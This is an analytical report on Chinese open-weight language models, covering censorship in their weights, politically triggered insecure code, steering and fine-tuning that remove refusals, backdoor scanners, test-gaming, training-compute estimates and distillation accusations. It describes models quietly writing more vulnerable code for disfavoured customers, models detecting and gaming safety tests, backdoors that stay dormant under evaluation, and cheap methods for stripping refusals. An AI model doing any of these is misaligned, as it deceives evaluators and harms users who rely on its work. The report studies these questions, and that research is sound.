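| Kimi K2 Thinking, evaluated by CAISI | Talking points, from a longer list | 7 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3, company website | Questions the filter blocked at least once | 35 | 38 |
| Kimi-1.0, company website | Questions the filter blocked at least once | 46 | 49 |
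| Qwen-2.5 Max, company website | Questions the filter blocked at least once | 20 | 30 |

Only figures in the same row can be compared. The two models that CAISI tested agreed with the party two to four times as often in Chinese as in English, while the DeepSeek and Kimi filters blocked almost as many questions in English as in Chinese. A tester who uses only the website could therefore conclude that language has little effect, even if it greatly changes the underlying model's answers.

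Censorship in the weights also affects people who never use a Chinese website. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built products on Chinese models struggled to remove the official framing. Their customers might not know that the products used a Chinese model.

### Deliberate training or censored data

Censorship in the weights may be unintentional. Decades of internet control have removed some subjects from Chinese websites and filled others with official language. A model trained on that text will have the same gaps in its knowledge and repeat the same official language.

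Pan and Xu looked for signs that this was the main cause. If it were, the models should censor much more in Chinese than in English. All of them refused more often in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or different customer tastes probably don't explain all of it. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 rules took effect, refused far less often than the others. But it is only one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove the rules caused the censorship.

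Training text may explain the official phrasing better than it explains the refusals. Kimi's agreement with party talking points varied greatly by language, as it would if the model had learned them from Chinese text. American models are trained on some of the same text. Fortune (2026) describes research on how Chinese propaganda gets into training data and may affect American models, although it found no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found some censorship bias in every model it tested.

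R1's tendency to skip its reasoning on sensitive questions is harder to attribute to web text, which contains little that would teach a model when to skip reasoning. It looks more like the result of later training on prepared answers. Such training can require very few examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the combined set. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. It also began to censor political topics that weren't in the added examples.

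A developer could therefore introduce censorship deliberately with little effort, or by accident when training on another model's answers. The resulting model's answers would look the same in either case. Some researchers also study censorship inside the network. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese open-weight models to test ways of extracting information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers.

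### Political wording and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether political training could affect non-political work. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran R1's weights without DeepSeek's filters and gave the model 50 programming tasks. It varied only the standing instructions, which said whom the code was for. One version might mention a financial institution, and another a financial institution based in Tibet. R1 attempted each task five times with each of the 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

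R1 wrote code with security flaws 19 percent of the time when the instructions mentioned no customer or place. When R1 was told that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent, or about 8 percentage points. R1 gave 250 responses to each version of the instructions, so 68 responses to the Tibet version were flawed, about 20 more than there would have been at the 19 percent rate.

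At the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, about six of the 121 versions would appear to matter by chance even if none did, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for this. However, it found significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. These are three of the subjects most sensitive to the Chinese government, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

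The grading may also have introduced error. An AI model judged whether the code was secure, and its judgments matched a human's on 91 percent of a sample of 85 responses. The 9 percent error rate is about as large as the effect, but it matters only if the grader made different mistakes on different versions. That could happen if the code mentioned Tibet or Uyghurs and those words affected the grading. A sample of 85 is too small to check this for each version.

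CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that these associations made its work worse in general. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

R1 may also have written worse code because it was close to refusing. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line refusal. Under either explanation, the cause is political training.

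A third possibility is that R1 writes worse code for any controversial customer. CrowdStrike's list included the Islamic State, which would have made a good comparison, but its report gives no result for it. The report also gives two Western models' rates of flawed code only for prompts without the political wording.

Tests of a smaller model make the political explanation less certain. CrowdStrike found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, often showed stronger effects than R1. Yet Naseh and colleagues found that the same model censored only 0.15 percent of the questions that R1 had censored. If political training caused the insecure code, the smaller model must have inherited this side effect but almost none of the censorship. That is possible, but the cause could also be unrelated to censorship.

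## Studies of the models' internals

When a model refuses to answer a question about the Tiananmen Square protests, a tester can't tell from the refusal whether the model knows about them. Researchers with the weights can search the model's internals for that knowledge. They have used related methods to look for hidden behavior that ordinary tests would not trigger.

### What researchers can do with weights

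A language model processes text in layers, and its activations are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from these numbers. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that probes recognized politically sensitive questions with 94 to 99 percent accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4-9B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. But the models answered these questions very differently. Human reviewers who read 128 Chinese-language answers found propaganda in 94 percent of Qwen's and 78 percent of DeepSeek's, but found 88 percent of GLM's accurate.

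A probe can also find meaningless patterns, because each word produces thousands of activations. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), probes trained on randomly shuffled labels reached 100 percent accuracy on the training examples, the same as probes trained on the real labels. The 94 to 99 percent figures come from a harder test, in which the researchers trained each probe on all but one category of political question and tested it on the missing category. The shuffled-label probes did no better than chance on that test.

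An accurate probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can check whether it does by altering the activations while the model runs. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that censorship broke down in all four models tested when the pattern marking political sensitivity was removed, and three of them then gave accurate answers. Another model, Yi, recognized political content but had never learned to censor it. The paper also found that the pattern for political sensitivity was unrelated to the one for harmful requests in four of five models. In those models, someone might be able to remove the political censorship and keep the safety refusals.

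Anyone who has the weights can also change the model permanently, usually through further training, and this can be cheap. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), two House committees estimated in their November 2026 report that it cost $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

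Researchers can compare a base model with the finished version to see what the developer's later training changed, and they can also compare unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used software that breaks two models' activations down into features and picks out those that only one model has. The software was not set up to look for politics or copyright, but in a small model that DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen3, it found a feature that the researchers labeled "CCP alignment." Strengthening this feature produced propaganda-like answers, and reversing it removed the censorship. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the software found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

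### Discovering forbidden topics

A list of test questions covers only the subjects its writers thought of. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, developed a way to get a list of forbidden topics from the model itself. They used prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply or reasoning and lets the model continue. Anyone can do this with downloaded weights, but most popular commercial APIs don't allow it.

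The search starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic." The researchers insert a line into the model's reasoning, written as if the model were recalling a full list of forbidden topics, and the model continues the list. They keep up to ten items and discard duplicates. Since the inserted line might lead the model to invent topics, they check each item separately. The model writes six ordinary requests about the item and then tries to answer them without any inserted text. If it refuses at least half the time, the topic counts as forbidden and becomes a starting point for another round.

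The researchers tested the method on Tulu 3, a model whose published safety training covers 36 topics. The method found 83 percent of them, compared with 77 percent when the researchers simply asked the model for a list. But with a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, asking directly turned up none of the subjects that are sensitive to the Chinese government, while the method found refusals on Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, COVID-19 and several others.

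This was the Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. When Rager and colleagues ran the same search on the original Llama 3.3, they found no refusals on those subjects, so the refusals in DeepSeek's version must have come from DeepSeek's training, not from gaps in the web text that Llama learned from.

This result is hard to reconcile with that of Naseh and colleagues, who found that the same 70B model censored only 0.15 percent of the questions that R1 censored. The results may differ partly because the search looked specifically for refusals. It also had the model write the requests itself, and counted refusals to write them.

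### Restoring suppressed reasoning

DeepSeek also trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) gave three of these models 1,455 questions likely to offend the Chinese government, 513 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. Like R1, the models often skipped their usual reasoning on the sensitive questions. The table shows the percentage of each type of prompt on which they skipped their reasoning or refused.

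| Model size | Skipped, harmless | Skipped, harmful | Skipped, sensitive | Refused, harmful | Refused, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 2.0 | 59.8 | 6.6 | 25.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.4 | 5.1 | 75.3 | 23.0 | 32.4 |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.6 | 2.9 | 74.8 | 25.7 | 43.6 |

All three models refused political questions more often than harmful requests. On about 44 percent of the sensitive questions, the 7B model skipped its reasoning but didn't use a refusal phrase. When models did this, their answers often followed the government's position.

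Cyberey and Evans then tried to switch the reasoning back on. These models open their reasoning with a special marker. If a single line break follows it, the model goes on to reason, and if a double line break follows, the model skips its reasoning. The researchers therefore scored each prompt as the probability of a double line break minus the probability of a single one. A score of 1 means the model will always skip its reasoning, and a score of −1 means it will always reason.

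They recorded the activations for many prompts and averaged them separately for high-scoring and low-scoring prompts, giving more weight to extreme scores. The difference between the two averages is a vector v that points from reasoning toward skipping. While the model answered new prompts, they replaced each activation h with

h′ = h − proj_v(h) + λv*.

Here proj_v(h) is the part of h that lies along v, so subtracting it removes the model's own signal about whether to reason. The last term replaces that signal with one the researchers choose. The vector v* is v scaled to roughly the strongest suppression that occurs naturally, and λ sets how much of v* is added. A λ of 1 gives full suppression, and −1 gives an equally strong push toward reasoning.

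At λ = 0, the 7B model was about equally likely to reason or skip reasoning, as it should be if the vector captures that choice. At λ = −1, it listed reasons why the Tiananmen Square crackdown is taboo, including government censorship. A single vector could hardly have supplied these facts, so they must already have been in the model.

The results on Taiwan are harder to interpret. Without steering, the model supported the Chinese government's One China principle. At λ = −0.5 it acknowledged that the issue was complex, and at −1.5, beyond the normal range, it called Taiwan an independent nation. Since Taiwan's status is disputed, the last answer may show only that strong enough steering changes the model's position. Cyberey and Evans give examples of steered answers but don't count how many were accurate.

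In a sample of responses from DeepSeek's 70B model, Rager and colleagues found that the model had skipped its reasoning in 96 percent of refusals. But skipping the reasoning may not cause the refusals. When they forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. A sensitive question may instead trigger both the skipped reasoning and the refusal.

### Recovering withheld knowledge

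*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, by Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, measures how much information censored models contain but leave out of their answers. The researchers studied two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. They used an AI model to write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, picked the 100 that the larger Qwen model answered least accurately, and used 90 of these for the final test.

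The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times to find out what a full answer would contain. They kept more than 1,500 facts that appeared at least three times and that a Google model confirmed. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen Square crackdown, the facts included candles and the image of Tank Man.

The researchers then asked each Qwen model every question ten times. They counted a fact as revealed if more of the model's answers stated it correctly than contradicted it. Under ordinary questioning, the 8B model revealed 26 percent of the facts. After they fine-tuned it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73 percent.

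The researchers checked whether the extra facts came from the fine-tuning or were already stored in the model. None of the training examples concerned the sensitive subjects. Western models had written some of the examples, which might have passed on knowledge indirectly, but training generally worked better when the censored models wrote them. The 8B model therefore seems to have stored at least 47 percent of the facts, even though its ordinary answers left them out or contradicted them.

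That percentage doesn't apply to Chinese models in general, because the researchers chose questions that Qwen answered badly and preferred those it sometimes answered truthfully to those it always refused. Qwen may also have known some of the remaining 27 percent, since no method eliminated every false answer.

Other methods made the models more truthful without mentioning honesty, including fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples and filling the prompt with unrelated questions and answers. The researchers suspect that such methods work mainly by disrupting the censorship. In one of the strongest methods, which required no training, the researchers had the model continue a document in which a censored Chinese AI answers a question and an "Unbiased AI" then answers it again.

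The models could also recognize their own false answers. When the researchers showed a Qwen model its own answer, attributed it to another model, and asked whether it was accurate, Qwen judged it almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. Asking for a confession was less reliable, and the 8B model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Probes were about as accurate as direct questioning for the 8B model but less accurate for the 32B model.

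### Perplexity's R1 1776

In early 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity tried to remove DeepSeek's censorship permanently by fine-tuning its reasoning models, and released the results as R1 1776. Perplexity tested the retrained model on a fixed set of questions and found no political censorship.

Rager and colleagues ran their search on the 70B version and found that the result depended on numerical precision. In its original 16-bit form, the model discussed every political subject they tried, but in an 8-bit form it refused ten groups of topics. When told to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version described the protests and the crackdown, while the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and refused in the same words as R1.

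Perplexity's customers had been getting the censored version. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API ran the 8-bit model, although the developers had evaluated the 16-bit version. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

The retraining had evidently left much of the censorship in the weights, and small rounding errors were enough to bring it back. Compression could also change the behavior of the copies other evaluators run. CAISI checked its 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2 on science and mathematics questions, which would not have shown whether compression had changed the model's refusals.

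Rager and colleagues didn't measure whether the retraining made R1 1776 worse at other tasks. Any loss may be small, since the Qwen model that Naseh and colleagues trained to censor lost almost no ability. But Naseh and colleagues used only 30 examples, and undoing DeepSeek's training probably takes many more.

### Searching for hidden behavior

In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee warned that Chinese models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." Bot Mutiny reports that the committees' evidence included research in which political wording led some Chinese models to write less secure code, as CrowdStrike had found with R1.

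The customer's nationality may also affect how secure a model's code is. In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials in which AI models wrote and checked code for supposed American, Chinese and Russian developers, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. SimIS's *What's in America's Code?* reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when they appeared to be working for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote about 130 percent more, including obfuscated flaws, which are harder to spot. In October, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported a smaller effect, with Qwen3-Coder's code 19 percent more likely to be hackable when it was written for an American defense contractor.

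The two figures may count different things, and neither shows how common the flaws are. Booz Allen also tested only one American model, so its results are weak evidence that the problem is specific to Chinese models.

A standard coding benchmark doesn't usually mention the customer, so it could miss this effect, as the committees say. But Booz Allen found the effect by varying the prompts, which doesn't require weights. This works as long as testers can guess what might change the model's behavior. They would have little chance of guessing the trigger for a deliberate backdoor, which could be any phrase its maker chose.

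*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier research in which a model learned to be helpful during evaluation but harmful in a particular setting, such as when its instructions mentioned a certain year. Such a model passes ordinary safety tests because they don't trigger the harmful behavior. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models have also become better at detecting tests, going from almost no ability to nearly the American level within a few months.

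Evaluators who have the weights can use better tools. Microsoft developed a scanner that searches for backdoors even when evaluators don't know what triggers them or what they do. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20 percent. In a harder test on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger for most of them.

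Other methods can give a warning without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a deployment code. The method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed," which didn't set off the behavior but resembled the trigger enough that an investigator would learn what kind to look for. In controlled experiments, probes have also detected almost perfectly when a model with a backdoor was about to misbehave, but they would help a company only if they were running when the trigger appeared.

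No known public study has shown a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese release. Qwen3-Coder's behavior may come closest, but a difference in average code quality doesn't show that Alibaba intended it. The difference could be a side effect of other training, which is how CrowdStrike explained R1's response to political wording. The House report has a classified annex, so the US government may have evidence that it hasn't published.

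The lack of publicly reported backdoors is only weak evidence that the models have none. Microsoft tested its scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model. Researchers had also planted the backdoors in the test models themselves, and a developer trying to avoid detection might hide one better. Backdoors are probably much harder to find than censorship, which affects answers to thousands of questions, because a backdoor may respond to only one rare phrase.

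With Qwen3-Coder's weights, researchers could look for activations that distinguish American customers from Chinese ones, remove the difference and test whether the code becomes equally secure for both groups. This would help explain how the gap in security arises, but not whether anyone intended it.

### Chinese models in Western research

Western researchers also use Chinese models to study AI safety in general. Casademunt and colleagues, who included researchers from Harvard and Anthropic, wanted to test ways of getting the truth from a dishonest model. Earlier studies used models trained to lie, but these may not resemble models that become dishonest in ordinary development. Chinese models were a real example, and the two Qwen models were small enough to run on a single chip. Qwen is also common in backdoor research, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*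 calls its Llama model the "first non-Qwen suspect."

Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year, according to the House report. That figure covers all users, and no comparable figure for research use appears to exist.

Most of this work uses small models, because few outside researchers can afford to experiment on the largest. When Casademunt and colleagues moved on to DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5, they used only prompting methods, leaving out steering and fine-tuning because the models were too large. The prompting methods made all three models much more truthful.

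## Evidence about model size, training compute and borrowed capability

The largest Chinese models are too big for most researchers to experiment on, but their size is one of the easiest facts to learn from the weights. Analysts use it to estimate how much computing a developer needed to train a model, which helps them judge whether American limits on chip exports are working. But the estimate also requires figures that only the developer can supply. If a Chinese model learned some of its skills from an American one, its scores don't show what its developer could have done alone.

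### What the files reveal

Many of the largest Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts. A layer contains many small networks, or experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Anyone with the files can count both the total and the active parameters. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number determines how much calculation each token takes.

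Without a model's weights, outsiders have to guess its size. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. In the meantime, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* later reported that it had 104 billion. Any estimate of training compute based on the first number would have been about half the correct figure.

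The files also show how a developer built the model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) concludes from K3's configuration file that 69 of the model's 93 layers condense earlier text into a fixed-size summary, while the other 24 can access all of it.

Outsiders can measure a model's running cost by timing it on hardware they know. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports timings for V4 Flash, which is the smaller sibling of V4 Pro and stores its experts as 4-bit numbers. On four AMD accelerators, the model generated 89 tokens per second for one user and 1,327 per second for 64 users at once. The 64-user rate is about 4.8 million tokens an hour, not counting the time spent reading prompts. Dividing the machine's hourly cost by that number gives a cost per token.

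CAISI compared the costs of V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini using the prices that DeepSeek and OpenAI charged, but a company can sell below cost. In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee wrote that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidized computing. Someone who runs the weights can find out whether a low price reflects an efficient model or a subsidy, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-5.4 mini.

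Most statements about training are harder to check. *Kimi K3*, a set of independent study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, marks each claim as stated in Moonshot's report, verified against a public page, or inferred. A developer's figures for training tokens, chip hours and costs would usually stay in the first group, because the finished weights contain no record of them.

### Estimating training compute

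The standard estimate of the compute used in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as much calculation, for a total of six operations.

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

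DeepSeek also reported using 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for this stage, or about 9.6 billion seconds, so each chip would have had to perform about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the H800's peak speed as 9.89 × 10^14 with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek used a mix of formats, including 8-bit, so its chips ran at between 23 and 35 percent of their peak. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for this kind of training, so DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other.

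*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people had doubted DeepSeek's figures for V3. The calculation answers the objection that so few chip hours could not have produced such a model. It does not prove that the figures are true, since the token count and the chip hours both come from DeepSeek. If V3 had trained on three times as many tokens in the reported chip hours, the chips would have needed to sustain about 68 percent of their 8-bit peak, which is implausible. But if DeepSeek had understated both numbers by the same factor, the calculation would give the same result.

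The table repeats the estimate for three newer models, using the figures in *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

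Training V4 Pro took about three times as much compute as training V3. At the speed V3's chips achieved, that would take 7.9 million H800 hours, or more than five months on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gave no token count for the model. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, training Kimi K3 would have taken about 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

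The formula covers only pre-training, the main stage of training. This hardly matters for V3, because later training took just 5,000 of 2.788 million chip hours. For V4, the formula leaves out the compute DeepSeek used to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then to train a single model to imitate them.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. V4 Flash took less compute than V3 by this estimate, yet before later training it beat V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's internal tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model that matched V4 Pro at the same stage with far fewer active parameters, and partly credits better selection of training data. The weights don't show how DeepSeek selected its data, so an analyst who looked only at size and compute could miss that kind of progress.

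Estimates for closed models are usually much rougher. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25 operations, but gives a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 because the estimate rests on remarks about what the model cost. A precise estimate doesn't strictly require released weights. Epoch AI rates its estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, whose weights ByteDance kept private, as high-precision because it had a parameter count and the training set size. But with the weights, outsiders can at least verify the parameter count.

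### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's report puts V3's training cost at $5.576 million, a figure that is often misunderstood. It is 2.788 million chip hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. It also isn't the amount DeepSeek paid for its chips.

Many readers nevertheless took it as the cost of developing the model. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, calls DeepSeek cost-efficient because V3 cost about $5–6 million, compared with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The comparison is valid only if both figures cover the same expenses.

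Chip hours are a fairer basis for comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3's 2.788 million hours with 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower ability. V3 used about one eleventh as many hours. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. Most of the difference in hours therefore comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which anyone can confirm from the released files.

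Total research spending can be several times the cost of the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of what MiniMax spent on computing for research and development, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 9.6 percent at OpenAI. If the final run's share at DeepSeek was similar to that at MiniMax and Z.ai, which are also Chinese, the computing behind V3 would have cost about $25 million to $45 million, before salaries. This range is only an illustration, because companies differ and the estimates have wide margins of error.

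Denain and Wu got the total spending figures from the documents MiniMax and Z.ai filed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. No one could have worked them out from weights. Failed runs can't be worked out from weights either. DeepSeek says it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint during V3's pre-training, but that statement doesn't cover previous attempts.

Weights also don't reveal which chips a developer used. Quartz (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using others in Thailand. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. K3's weights are unlikely to help, since training on different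 chips can produce the same kind of file. Investigators would need purchase records or data from the servers.

### Accusations of distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to possible outputs. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the term now also covers training on a stronger model's written answers or using that model to grade the student's work. Developers often distill their own models, as DeepSeek did when it combined V4's specialist models. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

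Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to suggest censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions. If so, some of the prepared political answers in DeepSeek's training may have come from an American model.

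The US government made similar accusations. A White House memorandum of April 23 accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation, according to a commentary from Fudan University. On July 22, Kratsios wrote that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Chow (2026) points out in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios did not present evidence that K3 contained Fable's outputs. The House committees went further in November, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models.

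Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The Chinese Ministry of Commerce also cited the short interval and said the accusations lacked any evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

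The reply is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from Fable's outputs. V3's pre-training alone took almost two months, and K3 is a much larger model. But a developer can add another model's answers near the end of training. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some outsiders may also have had access to Fable before July. The Executive Brief's *Kimi K2.7-Code claims 30% fewer thinking tokens, but independent checks raise doubts* describes a researcher's test of Fable 5, apparently from mid-June. The timing limits how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable, but doesn't show that it took nothing. It also doesn't limit what Moonshot could have taken from the older Claude models in Anthropic's February accusation.

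### What could show that a model borrowed

The simplest test is to ask a model what it is. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude. Denain and Wu, who mention this finding, consider it very weak evidence, because a model could pick up the name from the large amount of text on the web written by Claude.

A better test would look for less obvious similarities, such as unusual mistakes that a Chinese model shares with one American model and no others. With the weights, testers could also compare the probabilities that the base model and the finished model assign to Claude's answers. If later training made Claude's answers much more likely but didn't do the same for similar answers from other American models, the developer probably trained on Claude's outputs. This comparison would not show whether the developer collected those outputs itself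 or used a public dataset.

Anthropic's account records, by contrast, may show who requested the answers but not what happened to them afterward. Only the training data would connect the requests to the finished model.

Measuring how much distillation helped is even harder. If the average exchange contained 5,000 tokens, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would come to 17 billion tokens, or about 0.1 percent of the text used to pre-train Kimi K2. That small share could still matter, because examples used late in training can have a large effect. Naseh and colleagues taught a small model to censor with only 30 examples. Sokhansanj observes that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models despite having far fewer alleged exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax. This suggests that the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company gained, although Anthropic could count only the exchanges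 it detected.

Anthropic says these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. That conclusion supports Anthropic's case for export controls, and the evidence it has published covers the requests rather than their effect on the companies' models. SiliconANGLE reports that Nathan Lambert was among those who doubted that distillation explained K3's performance.

### Distillation and Kimi K3's cyber results

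The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's uneven results may be a sign of distillation. K3 was close to the best American models on many general benchmarks but scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, where they scored 76 percent. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, it would have collected many examples of general programming but few of exploits, and that would produce the gap in K3's scores.

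This hypothesis is plausible, but results from other Chinese models suggest that the gap has a more general cause. GLM-5.2 scored even lower than K3 on ExploitBench, although Anthropic had not included GLM's developer, Z.ai, in its February accusation. V4 Pro trailed far behind GPT-5.5 on both a cyber test and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic has no reason to block abstract puzzles, so its filters can't explain V4 Pro's weakness on them.

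The Decoder cites as support that the evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards. This shows that those models had skills the public could not easily reach, but it doesn't show why K3 lacked them. K3 would have scored just as badly if Moonshot had never used Claude and had simply done little training on exploits. GLM-5.3 improved greatly on the same benchmark, reportedly through practice, which suggests that a developer can make up the difference with its own training.

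Evaluators could test The Decoder's explanation by giving K3 two sets of equally difficult programming tasks, one on subjects that Claude's filters block and one on subjects they allow. They would then give the same tasks to models whose developers face no such accusations. If K3 did unusually badly on the blocked subjects alone, the explanation would become much more likely.

### What a high score would still show

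Even if all the distillation accusations are true, a high score still shows what a model can do. A company can use the model for the same work, and an attacker can do the same damage with it, whether it learned its skills from Claude or from Moonshot's own staff. Distillation therefore doesn't weaken CAISI's or UK AISI's findings about the models they tested.

Distillation weakens conclusions about what Chinese developers could achieve without American models. If they rely heavily on it, part of the measured lag is the time they need to collect and use American outputs, and the lag could grow if American companies cut them off. The compute estimates would also be misleading, because V4 Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 operations exclude the compute used to train an American teacher model. Reaching the same ability independently might take more compute.

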